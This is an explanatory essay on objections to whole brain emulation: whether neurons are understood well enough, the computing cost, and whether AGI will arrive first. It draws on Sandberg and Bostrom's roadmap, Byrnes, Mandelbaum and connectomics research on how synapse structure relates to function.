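# Objections to whole brain emulation: functional accuracy, computational cost and timelines

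## What is whole brain emulation, and what are the three objections to it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would run a model of a particular brain on a computer, in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain would. It is also called mind uploading, and the result is called an upload, an em or a digital person. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Supporters hope for workers who can be copied, backups of individual lives, a test bed for psychiatry, or machine intelligence that starts out with human values. Skeptics usually give one of three reasons for doubt: neuroscientists know too little about how neurons work, the computation would be wastefully expensive, or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work) will come first. These objections concern feasibility, cost and timing respectively, so answering one does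 not necessarily answer the others.

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals, in a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres. A neuron receives input along its branches, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, roughly 2,000 for every neuron. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a mouse about 70 million.

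Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with use. This plasticity, which takes place over milliseconds to years, is how a brain learns. Slower chemical signals, such as dopamine, alter how neurons and synapses respond, which is called neuromodulation.

### From a living brain to a running model

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the work into three steps.

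Researchers begin by recording activity in living brains. Electrodes record individual spikes from hundreds or a few thousand neurons. Microscopes record far more cells, but at a slower rate, using molecules that glow when a neuron is active. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see how the rest of the network responds, which gives evidence of causation and not only correlation. The recordings provide measurements that a wiring map lacks, such as how fast a given cell fires and how its synapses behave. Researchers can also check whether the finished model reproduces the recorded activity.

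The next step is the scan, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells well but reveals little about which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels a neuron has, although these help determine how strong the synapse is and how readily the neuron fires. Expansion microscopy, which uses a gel to swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, keeps more of this molecular information.

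Finally, programmers build a model from both kinds of data and run it. Simple models treat each neuron as a single electrical unit, a "point neuron", that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. More elaborate models divide each neuron into connected compartments and track the ion channels in each. Synapses can have fixed strengths or follow rules that change them with activity. The model then needs a simulated or robotic body to sense and move with. If its activity or behaviour differs from the animal's, the researchers collect better data.

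No one could do all of this on one person, because no method records every neuron in a living human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording in large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. They propose learning in worms, fish larvae and flies how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying that knowledge to a larger brain that they have scanned but only partly recorded.

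### Emulation and simulation

The vocabulary comes from an older roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). It followed a two-day workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap a first draft and left ethics and personal identity aside. They also adopted Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who designs a theoretical technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them.

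Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" to mean matching a system's outputs, and "emulation" to mean matching them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text, so it can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

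Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter definition. Suppose the original system's state x changes from moment to moment by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gets the same inputs, starts from nearly the same state and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F and f are the same rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

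Requiring an emulation to behave exactly as the original brain would have is too strict. Circuits of only three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny initial differences grow until two systems behave differently, and a whole brain very probably has chaotic dynamics too. But brains are also noisy, and people stay themselves despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passes this test will do something the original might have done, though not exactly what it would have done.

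Emulating a brain "at some chosen level of detail" requires a level below which the details can be replaced by a summary of their effects. Software that lets a modern computer run programs written for an old one, for example, reproduces the old machine's processor and memory but ignores the currents in its transistors, because the machine's logic does not depend on the exact currents. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and brain emulation needs something like it. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as separate from whether a model counts as an emulation, so the label does not guarantee quality. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons.

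### Who wants digital humans, and what for

The economic case predates the roadmap. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it, and asked what would happen to wages. Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer were content for a copy of herself to exist as long as it could support itself. Lenders could finance the copy's hardware against its future earnings. She, or any like-minded uploaded lawyer, would keep making copies until contract lawyers' pay fell close to the lowest wage such an upload would accept. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson extended this analysis to a whole economy of ems, or emulated minds. That economy might double in size every few weeks, and almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. The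 scenario depends on his assumption that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities.

Sandberg and Bostrom also mention economic reasons for emulation, but they list research first. They say an emulated brain would be an ideal subject for experiments and that computational neuroscience is already heading toward emulation. They add that emulation could provide backup copies of people, if it proves affordable and concerns about identity can be answered.

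In his 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky considers escape from death one of the lesser consequences of digital people. He expects larger effects on productivity, since digital people could be copied and run faster than biological ones, and on social science, since someone could send a copy off to meditate for several years and then compare notes. Digital people could also live wherever a computer can run, including other solar systems. Whoever controlled their virtual surroundings could keep a society fixed for a very long time, which he finds disturbing. He thinks the overall outcome could be very good or very bad.

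A newer motive is AI safety. In its report on the *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, presented emulation as a way to get software intelligence that is aligned with human values because it derives from human brains. Its announcement of a 2024 workshop on neurotechnology and safe AI added that if researchers could speed emulation up enough, aligned software minds might already exist when unaligned AGI became a danger. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue in which Sandberg took part, considers a more specific plan from the researcher known as davidad to upload people who work on AI alignment and run them faster. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, that AI risk first drew him to emulation, but that the speed of AI development has since made him less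 sure of the safety argument. He now puts more weight on what emulations could teach about the brain.

### The three objections

Each of the three objections disputes an assumption or emphasizes a risk that Sandberg and Bostrom identify in their roadmap. The roadmap lists among its assumptions that researchers can understand the brain's components well enough to model them accurately, and that people could build a computer able to run the model. It also names AI as a technology that might overtake emulation.

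The accuracy objection is that nobody knows enough about how neurons turn inputs into outputs and change as they learn to write the rules into a program. A connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, does not supply those rules, and a model with the wrong ones may run without behaving like the person it came from. People who work towards emulation often agree that a wiring diagram alone is too little to simulate a brain. One such researcher, profiled by MIT's McGovern Institute, wants to add the chemical signature of every connection and imaging of the whole animal as it behaves. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that if personality or conscious experience depends on neurochemistry as well as connections, the path to emulation is much less clear than its advocates suppose.

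The computational cost objection applies even if an emulation would work. Its proponents argue that an emulation has to compute trillions of synapses, whether or not the task needs them, while engineers can design an AI system for the task and the chip it runs on. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on AI-safety strategy, makes the strongest version of this claim, that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, even after distillation, in which engineers train a less compute-intensive model to reproduce what the original does.

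The timing objection is that human emulation is decades away, even by its supporters' estimates, while AGI may be much closer. By the time anyone can run a digital human, AI systems will already be doing the work it was meant to do, and the dangerous period in which it might have helped will be over. In the companion *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that we "don't seem anywhere near this today", and he thinks digital people could come within decades mainly because advanced AI might speed up the science.

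### How the objections depend on one another

The first question is how much detail an emulation needs. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain, from broad functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and membrane voltages, level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, and level 7 adds proteins and gene expression. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought emulation would require a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others thought researchers might need elements of levels 8 or 9, at least at first.

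That choice determines what the scan must record. The thinnest axons, and the necks of the small spines on which many synapses sit, can be 50 nanometres across or less, so the workshop settled on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres for levels 4 to 6. If particular proteins matter as well, the scan must also identify them. If the scan leaves out a measurement that turns out to matter, nobody can go back for it, because scanning destroys the brain.

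The level of detail also determines how much computing an emulation needs. For one mouse neuron, Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 0.3 million to 4 million floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the usual measure of computing speed), using models that run from a point neuron to a neuron with five compartments. Moving down the roadmap's levels steeply increases the computing needed, but tends to reduce the understanding required, since basic mechanics is better understood than the function of a brain region. This makes it hard to answer the objections about accuracy and computing together. A defender who adds biological detail to improve accuracy increases the computing needed, while one who simplifies the neurons to reduce it has to show that nothing important was lost. If the brain has no level of scale separation, then whole brain emulation is infeasible by Sandberg and Bostrom's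 own account.

To estimate a date, Sandberg and Bostrom take a level of detail, work out the scanning, storage and computing it requires, and project the earliest year in which someone could buy all of that at a given price. Any error in the assumed level of detail carries over into the forecast. The first emulation may also be the most expensive. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because their builders will not yet know what they can safely leave out.

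Whether emulation is wasteful also depends on when it arrives, because its cost has to be compared with that of the alternatives. In Hanson's scenario, other AI lags far behind, so an em has to cost less than a human worker. If AGI already exists, the em has to cost less than an AI system that does the same job. An emulation's purpose affects both how accurate it must be and how much a late arrival matters. A model for neuroscience might need only to act and learn as humans in general do, whereas a backup of someone's life would have to keep most of that person's memories and skills. Either could still be worth having after AGI. Foresight's plan, however, is to have aligned software minds in place before unaligned AGI, so emulations that arrived after that wouldn't serve it.

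## Must the brain be understood before it can be copied?

Nobody can yet explain how a brain produces a thought, which may seem reason enough to doubt that anyone could copy a brain. Supporters of emulation reply that copying a brain takes less knowledge than explaining it. A scribe can copy a book in a language she cannot read, as long as she can tell the letters from the stains. Much of the dispute is about whether neuroscientists could similarly identify the details that matter in a brain without knowing what they are for.

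### The argument from parts

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex responds to signals from knowing why it is organised as it is. They argue that emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level structure and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment, but not a theory of the whole brain. They call this assumption non-organicism. Researchers might know every part and every interaction and still not know how these give rise to intelligence or consciousness.

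The reasoning is easy to write down. Let s_i(t) be the state of component i at time t, and let u_i(t) stand for the signals that reach it through the wiring. The component's rule, f_i, gives its next state:

s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_i(t), u_i(t))

A computer that has every rule, the wiring and the starting states can calculate the next state of every component, and then each state after that. The calculation doesn't refer to beliefs or attention. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of synchronised oscillations, which the brain may use to bind separate features into one concept. If the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct model of those properties will oscillate too, even if its programmers don't know about binding.

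Hanson gives a reason to think people can learn the rules. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, quotes the passage from *The Age of Em* in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Hanson argues that the brain's main function is to process signals, and that evolution favoured brains that do it robustly. He infers that the physical variables that carry signals are largely insulated from the far more numerous ones that do not. Artificial ears and eyes work because engineers could exploit this insulation in the sense organs, and most signals inside the brain are spikes, which are easy to distinguish from other physical events. Brain cells are also small and limited in complexity, so people should understand their signalling in detail "within a millennium at the most". Since the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells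 do, anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the whole brain with proportionally more resources.

The last step is nearly true by definition. The hard part is obtaining the rules. Artificial ears and eyes are weak evidence that this can be done, because an implant only has to deliver signals to a living brain, which does the rest of the processing. Because Hanson's deadline is generous, his argument is also about what is eventually possible, and it gives no reason to think that neuroscientists will understand cells before circuits.

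The argument also does not cover rules that are only nearly right. In 2009 a post on a New Atlantis blog criticised press reports that an IBM simulation had matched a cat's brain. Its author accepted that a perfect low-level model could run without anyone understanding the mind, just as Newton could have simulated a falling apple without discovering mechanics. But he pointed out that nobody knew whether small errors in modelling the neurons would cancel out or accumulate, as they can when a computer's processor malfunctions at a low but regular rate. A physicist replied in the comments that neurons are too noisy for exact biological accuracy to matter for function.

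The physicist's reply works for only some errors. If n neurons make independent errors of typical size σ, the error in their average is about σ/√n, so averaging over a large population can remove much of the noise. But if a modeller gives every neuron the same slightly wrong rule, averaging does not reduce the shared error. Even a small local disturbance can sometimes matter. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions.

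### What the argument assumes about minds

The claim that the copy would have a mind, and not only behave as if it did, requires further assumptions, which Mandelbaum sets out in *Everything and More*. He grants physicalism, here the view that every mental event is a physical event. Supporters of emulation then need functionalism, on which a state counts as a belief because perception causes it, it serves as a premise in reasoning, and it combines with desires to produce action. If this role is all that matters, a silicon brain could have beliefs too, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

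Mandelbaum finds functionalism reasonable for beliefs but much less so for experiences, such as seeing green. Two of the three main theories of consciousness he considers are compatible with emulation, because they describe consciousness in terms of roles that a computer could fill. In higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when another thought is about it. In global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many processes, such as reasoning and speech. In the third, the biological theory defended by the philosopher Ned Block, consciousness depends on the particular machinery of brains.

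Block cites experiments in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then picks a row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. Block concludes that people consciously see more than they can report, and that consciousness therefore cannot just be availability for report. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a live option, not that it is true.

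He also argues that a wiring diagram omits chemicals that affect the mind, since drugs can cause sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. A supporter of emulation must therefore either accept the biological theory, which threatens machine consciousness altogether, or say that the roles that matter belong to things smaller than neurons. The smaller those things are, the more researchers have to know and scan, and the less of a shortcut emulation is. If the copy must match the brain molecule for molecule, Mandelbaum considers the project unfeasible.

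This argument is strong against copying the wiring alone, but weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose workshop already expected that an emulation might need to include ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations. They therefore started close to the view that the relevant roles lie below the level of the neuron, and Mandelbaum does not show that every level between the neuron and the single molecule would fail. Sandberg and Bostrom also say that only a conscious emulation requires multiple realizability, and that one that could do a human job would not depend on any strong metaphysical assumption.

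Mandelbaum says that desire seems to involve feeling, so an upload that felt nothing might want nothing and do nothing. Its owners could not persuade it to work, and they could not repair it because they had copied the brain without understanding it. That seems right for a copy that left out the chemistry of motivation. But a model that reproduced all the brain's signalling would include the signals that made the original get up and work, whether or not the model felt anything.

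### Byrnes's case for reverse engineering

Byrnes, whose objection does not rely on doubts about consciousness, agrees with the other side that the first step is to map a human connectome and collect as much additional data as possible. He sees two routes from there. In the one he distrusts, researchers measure neurons until they know each type's input-output function, then assemble the model. Its source code would be an enormous list of numbered neurons, giving each one's properties, the neurons it connects to and the types of synapse between them.

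He prefers a route in which researchers first work out what the brain's circuits do. They then write the learning algorithms as readable code, with variables named "value function" or "prediction error vector", and take from the scan only the learned numbers that make up one person's memories, beliefs and desires. If they learn from this work that the scan missed something, they go back and measure it, though perhaps in someone else's brain.

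His first example is the release of milk. While young suckle, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire in synchronised bursts every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. According to the neuroscientist Gareth Leng, whose account Byrnes follows, this was puzzling because no synapses or electrical junctions linked the cells. Oxytocin released inside the brain seemed to be involved, but the cells' spikes did not govern that release. The explanation took another twenty years. In Leng's 2008 computer model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

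Modellers who scanned this region without knowing about suckling could include every synapse and every cell's response to incoming spikes, and still get simulated cells that fire without coordination. Nothing in the output would identify that as a mistake. Someone who starts from the function can specify that these cells produce a pulse every few minutes during suckling, and leave the mechanism for later. Leng's colleagues knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce and had unusually easy access to the cells, but the work still took them decades.

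In another example, Byrnes describes how people come to dislike a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, but not if they feel sick within minutes or only after several days. He cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, who found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex. A new taste starts two molecular processes there after 15 to 30 minutes. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight.

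Suppose a laboratory measures such a neuron and assumes that its response depends only on the last few seconds of input. The same input may still produce different responses on different days because of something the animal ate that morning. The laboratory has then left a variable out of s_i in the equation above. The researchers will probably put the difference down to noise, and more recordings of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Byrnes suspects that this matters well beyond taste. People seem to find an idea easier to use if they were thinking about it three hours ago than if they last thought about it yesterday, and an upload meant to do research might need whatever mechanism causes this.

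Byrnes's third case is the cell nucleus, where a few researchers argue that neurons store memories, for instance through changes in gene expression. He thinks they greatly overstate this and that learning mainly changes synapses, but he doubts that the effect is small enough to ignore. If a model of a circuit leaves out gene expression and fails to match the data, its builders cannot tell whether that omission or another is responsible, or how much the mismatch matters. If they knew what gene expression does in the circuit, they could judge what the model loses without it and perhaps find a simpler substitute.

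These cases reflect a disagreement about how many kinds of component and circuit the brain has. Copying the components looks easier if a few kinds make up many different circuits. Byrnes thinks the components may be about as varied as the circuits. For example, some synapses in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two, and one neuron's dendrite sends signals instead of receiving them. He estimates that there are at most hundreds or low thousands of distinct circuits, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the whole body. The same limit presumably applies to the components, so his argument implies that both lists are long but finite.

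One of Byrnes's examples is less convincing. He cites a book excerpt, which he says he has not checked, about decades of work on the few dozen neurons that drive rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Researchers know the wiring but still cannot fully explain how the circuit works. Supporters of emulation never promised an explanation, though, and Sandberg and Bostrom list this circuit among the few whose models are not far simpler than the real thing. The excerpt also says that the same neuron can behave very differently in different individuals. This is a bigger problem for supporters, because a rule measured in one animal may be wrong for the next.

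### Looking for errors without a theory

Sandberg and Bostrom partly agree. They say emulation is impossible without some functional understanding, because researchers need theories to recognise relevant data and some knowledge of higher-level phenomena to test a model. But they expect this to require far less than a full account of thought. They and Byrnes therefore disagree about how much understanding is necessary and whether it has to come first.

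The modellers of the hypothalamus lacked a target, which a recording could have given them. Someone using electrodes to record from a suckling animal would see synchronised bursts even without knowing what the bursts achieve. Likewise, one of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success is that a model should fall into recognisable states such as slow-wave sleep, which researchers can check without knowing what sleep is for. Such a recording can show that a model is missing something, but not what is missing.

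In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Davidad uses physical limits to narrow down what an emulation must include, without needing a theory of what any circuit is for. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, which leaves chemicals time to diffuse across a synapse but hardly any further. Any other signalling must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. Davidad concludes that the information processing in thought depends on membranes and synapses, and that modellers can ignore most of the rest. Commenters objected that the thinking people care about often takes more than five minutes and that learning can take hours. The taste experiments are an example of such slow learning. Davidad himself expects that uploads made by any method he knows of could not form memories, so his argument covers quick reactions better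 than study or research.

Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which details are essential "strictly empirical" and would settle it by experiment. They want the work on small animals to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals, so that researchers could find out which details a model needs to match the animal. Passive recordings often fit several sets of parameters, so the researchers would also have to switch neurons on and off and see whether the model responded as the animal did.

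In the dialogue about davidad's plan, Sandberg worries that this process might not converge. A flexible enough model can fit the data well and still be wrong, and a project could get stuck in "endless parameter-fiddling" without knowing what to investigate next. He suggests testing the methods on a case where the answer is known. Researchers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, turn it into a model of realistic neurons, fold that into a three-dimensional tissue, simulate a scan, and see whether their software could recover the original network. The test would catch faults in the pipeline but would not reveal a biological mechanism that nobody thought to include.

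Davidad suggests practising instead on organoids, small clusters of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers can record an organoid's activity while it is alive, then slice and scan it. Another participant pointed out that an organoid does not do anything, so there is no behaviour for the model to reproduce.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019), De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, says that nobody can yet put a limit on how much biological detail might matter to how the brain performs tasks. He thinks many common simplifications rest more on habit than on evidence, and that researchers should learn what mechanisms do before leaving them out. This supports Byrnes's view that understanding comes first, at least for models meant to run on little compute.

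One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that readable code contains only what its programmers noticed, so it could omit something subtle that a faithful model of every neuron would include by default. This is a fair point, since reverse engineers also have to decide what is relevant, and they rely on a theory that may be wrong. The oxytocin research partly supports both sides. The researchers needed a known behaviour to aim at and a long series of experiments on the parts, which is less than a theory of the brain but considerably more than a scan and a catalogue of cells.

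### Lo-fi uploading

Some people would avoid the problem by leaving out most of the biology. Another commenter on Byrnes's post had belonged to a group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" at an emulation workshop. The group agreed with Byrnes that building a brain from its low-level parts was far too complex and expensive. They argued that if the goal is a system that functions like the brain, engineers should train one directly.

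Their method is distillation from a living brain. A brain's inputs and outputs contain information about the processes that connect them, and a neural network trained on enough of both should recover some of those processes. The commenter thinks networks already do this on a small scale when they learn from millions of images captioned by people, partly distilling human vision.

The group proposed testing the approach on mice first. Engineers would fit cameras and sensors to the mice and to the walls of their enclosure, and build a matching virtual enclosure with a virtual mouse. They would then train a network to control the virtual body as the real mouse controls its own. They would train a second network to predict the first network's parameters from a brain scan, then combine the two so that they could use whatever data they had about an animal. Neuroscience would help them choose a suitable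 network, but the plan does not require a list of receptors.

The main objection is that behaviour contains too little information. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on a diary, which has to invent any memory the diary leaves out. If two brains would have produced the same recording, no training method can use it to distinguish them. By a rough calculation, ten years of continuous recording would have to yield about 540,000 independent bits every second to fix the strength of 170 trillion synapses at one bit each, far more than writing and speech provide.

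An advocate can answer that a functional copy does not need every synapse. Much of a brain's organisation is common to the species, so a network could learn it from many individuals, and the scan could supply what is particular to one. Recordings of neural activity would also reveal more than behaviour does. In the dialogue about his plan, davidad agrees that training on neural activity is somewhat better than training on words, because the data are closer to the processes that generate them. But he thinks such a model might still go wrong in situations unlike its training. He would rather measure the physical causes of behaviour and deduce what follows than infer those causes from examples.

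A related proposal, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, points out that a person's actions depend partly on events around them, so a model trained on data that omit those events has to predict the outside world as well as the person. The author considers this the plan's biggest obstacle, and thinks the training would have to take place in a very carefully constructed environment. The mouse enclosure, with sensors on every wall, comes close to that in a way that a human life does not.

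A copy trained only on inputs and outputs would count as a simulation, not an emulation. That might be enough for a digital worker. But the copy would lack any memories that had never influenced what the sensors picked up, unless the second network could read them from the scan, and without those memories it would be a poor backup of a person.

### Where the predictions differ

If the argument from parts is correct, a model built from measured components will do things that nobody programmed and nobody can yet explain. It might sleep, for example, or release oxytocin in pulses. Schons assumes roughly this order, with emulation before understanding, in an essay for Asimov Press that describes emulations as a tool for discovering the brain's solutions. Byrnes predicts that such a model will fail, and that its builders will be stuck until someone works out what the failing circuit is for. He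 therefore expects people to understand most of an emulation's code by the time it works.

Byrnes would prefer to be wrong. He thinks it would be safer to have an unreadable program that ran a single person who was kind and clever, and that broke whenever anyone altered it, than readable code that others could modify, for instance by giving the cortex ten times as many neurons. He also writes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that the work of understanding the brain would probably produce brain-like AGI before an emulation.

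An experiment could test these predictions against each other. One participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan suggested checking whether an uploaded worm remembers foraging patterns that it learned before the upload. One team could train an animal, and a second team that does not know what the animal learned could scan it and build the model. If measured parts are enough, the model should show the learned behaviour on its first run. Byrnes would expect it to fail until someone had identified how the animal stores that memory. A lo-fi copy should succeed if the animal used the memory while the sensors were recording. Otherwise, it should succeed only if the network that reads brain scans had learned to find the memory. A worm with 302 neurons might be simple enough to reverse-engineer completely, so success in a worm would be weaker evidence than success in a fly or a mouse.

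## What must be known about neurons beyond their wiring?

Neuroscientists have had most of the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. The animal has only 302 neurons, yet nobody has turned the diagram into a faithful model of its whole nervous system. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) say the main reason is missing data on how strongly and how quickly one neuron affects another. They repeat an earlier warning by the neuroscientists Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder that a wiring diagram would not be enough to predict the activity of even two neurons.

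### What the map leaves out

Electron microscopy mostly misses receptors and ion channels, which can change what a neuron does. Receptors are proteins on the receiving cell that respond to the transmitter chemical, and the same chemical can excite a cell through one receptor and inhibit it through another. Ion channels are pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, and a cell's mix of channels determines whether a steady input makes it fire once, regularly or in bursts.

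Some signals bypass chemical synapses. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between cells. Neuropeptides, which are small protein-like signalling molecules, can drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender, as oxytocin does in Byrnes's example of milk release. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also influence neurons. Haspel and colleagues say a model of the worm must also capture muscle activity and body shape.

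In 2013, Marder and Bargmann asked what a useful model would need to include besides wiring, such as whether each connection excites or inhibits. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, fly connectomes still lacked that information more than a decade later. This is a little harsh, because software can now predict a fly synapse's transmitter from images of the synapse. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) uses these predictions to guess which connections are excitatory, but the guess can be wrong and doesn't identify the receptor.

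In the worm, the signals missing from the wiring diagram seem strong enough to matter. Haspel and colleagues write that the pattern of synapses predicts the joint activity of neurons and muscles poorly, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on 23,433 pairs of worm neurons in which signalling often did not follow the wiring. Expansion microscopy can help with proteins, but neuropeptides and other modulators are harder because researchers also need to know when cells release them. Zanichelli and colleagues say recordings of this are still sparse.

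### Why recordings alone don't fill the gaps

Fitting a model to recordings does not settle the missing values, because very different values can match equally well. A simplified cell shows why. Suppose its membrane has only potassium channels, which pull the voltage towards −90 millivolts, and sodium channels, which pull it towards +50. If g_K and g_Na measure how easily current passes through each kind, the cell rests at

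V = (−90 g_K + 50 g_Na) / (g_K + g_Na)

With g_K = 10 and g_Na = 1, the resting voltage is about −77 millivolts. A cell with twice as many channels of both kinds rests at the same voltage, so a recording at rest cannot distinguish the two cells. Injecting a small current I distinguishes them, because it shifts the voltage by I / (g_K + g_Na), which is half as much in the cell with more channels.

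Neurons have many kinds of channel, and different combinations can produce similar patterns of spikes, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* points out that neuromodulators and drugs act on these same channels. Two models that fire alike under ordinary conditions may therefore respond differently to dopamine, and a modeller who had tested only those conditions would not know which to choose.

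The same ambiguity affects networks. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes a "student" network trained to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that has the same connections but different neuronal and synaptic properties. The shared connections were often not enough to determine how the network would behave, but recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, which is encouraging for cases where only part of a brain can be recorded. However, the teacher was itself an artificial network of the same form as the student, and a real brain may contain processes that are missing from any student network.

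Recordings can also suggest connections that are not there. If an unseen neuron Z drives both X and Y, they will rise and fall together even when X has no effect on Y. Pospisil and colleagues propose to get round this by making X sensitive to light and shining a randomly flickering laser on it. Since the flicker L has nothing to do with Z, the effect of X on Y is

β = cov(L, Y) / cov(L, X)

where cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together. In a simulation where the true effect was zero, ordinary regression settled on a false connection however much data it had, while the laser method converged on zero.

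A fly has over 100,000 neurons, and therefore more than ten billion possible effects of one neuron on another to estimate. The connectome makes this much easier, because only about one pair of neurons in 10,000 forms a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues begin by assuming that unconnected neurons have almost no direct effect on each other, and that the effect between connected ones is roughly proportional to the number of synapses. Either assumption can be revised if the data contradict it. In simulation, starting from these assumptions reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data.

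This was easier in the simulated flies than it would be in living ones, because the simulated flies' true connection strengths came from a distorted copy of the same connectome. Pospisil and colleagues acknowledge that in a living fly the effects may be only weakly related to the connectome, and that they probably change with the state of the nervous system.

Haspel and colleagues want to stimulate every neuron and every pair of neurons in the worm while recording all the others. They would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so that a typical worm has about two responsive neurons. They estimate that one automated set-up could process 50,000 worms a year, enough to cover all pairs. But a given pair would be responsive in one worm in 22,500, so each pair would turn up about twice a year. Measuring how the effect varies between individuals would take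 many set-ups or many years. The plan also leaves out learning, because each recording lasts only minutes.

Nobody could do this in a mammal. A single neuron in a rodent's cortex has thousands of inputs, about as many as there are connections in the worm's entire nervous system. Most of the missing values for a human brain would have to come from the scan, which is possible only if a synapse's function can be inferred from its structure.

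### How much structure reveals about strength

There is good evidence that a synapse's structure reveals something about its strength. For *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), researchers kept slices of mouse cortex alive and put electrodes into pairs of connected pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells there. They made one neuron fire and measured the voltage response in the other. Then they used light and electron microscopes to examine every place where the two cells might form a synapse. The strength of the response increased linearly with the size of the synapses.

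The doctoral thesis *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019) appears to describe the same experiments in more detail. Schuhknecht recorded 59 connected pairs, but only ten met his standards for both the recording and the anatomy, often because the dye had not filled the cells well enough. Those ten pairs were joined by 16 synapses in total, and each pair's average response was between 0.15 and 2.3 millivolts. The correlation between response and total synaptic area was 0.73. He also used a computer model of a neuron to estimate the response at each synapse, because signals weaken on their way to the cell body, and the relationship held.

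This is impressive work, but with only ten pairs, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Even if the true value is 0.73, size accounts for only about half of the variation in how the connections rank by strength. The ten usable pairs also had stronger responses than the 38 others that Schuhknecht analysed, and all of them came from one kind of connection in one layer of mouse cortex. Anyone building an emulation would need to know whether the same line relates size to strength in other kinds of connection.

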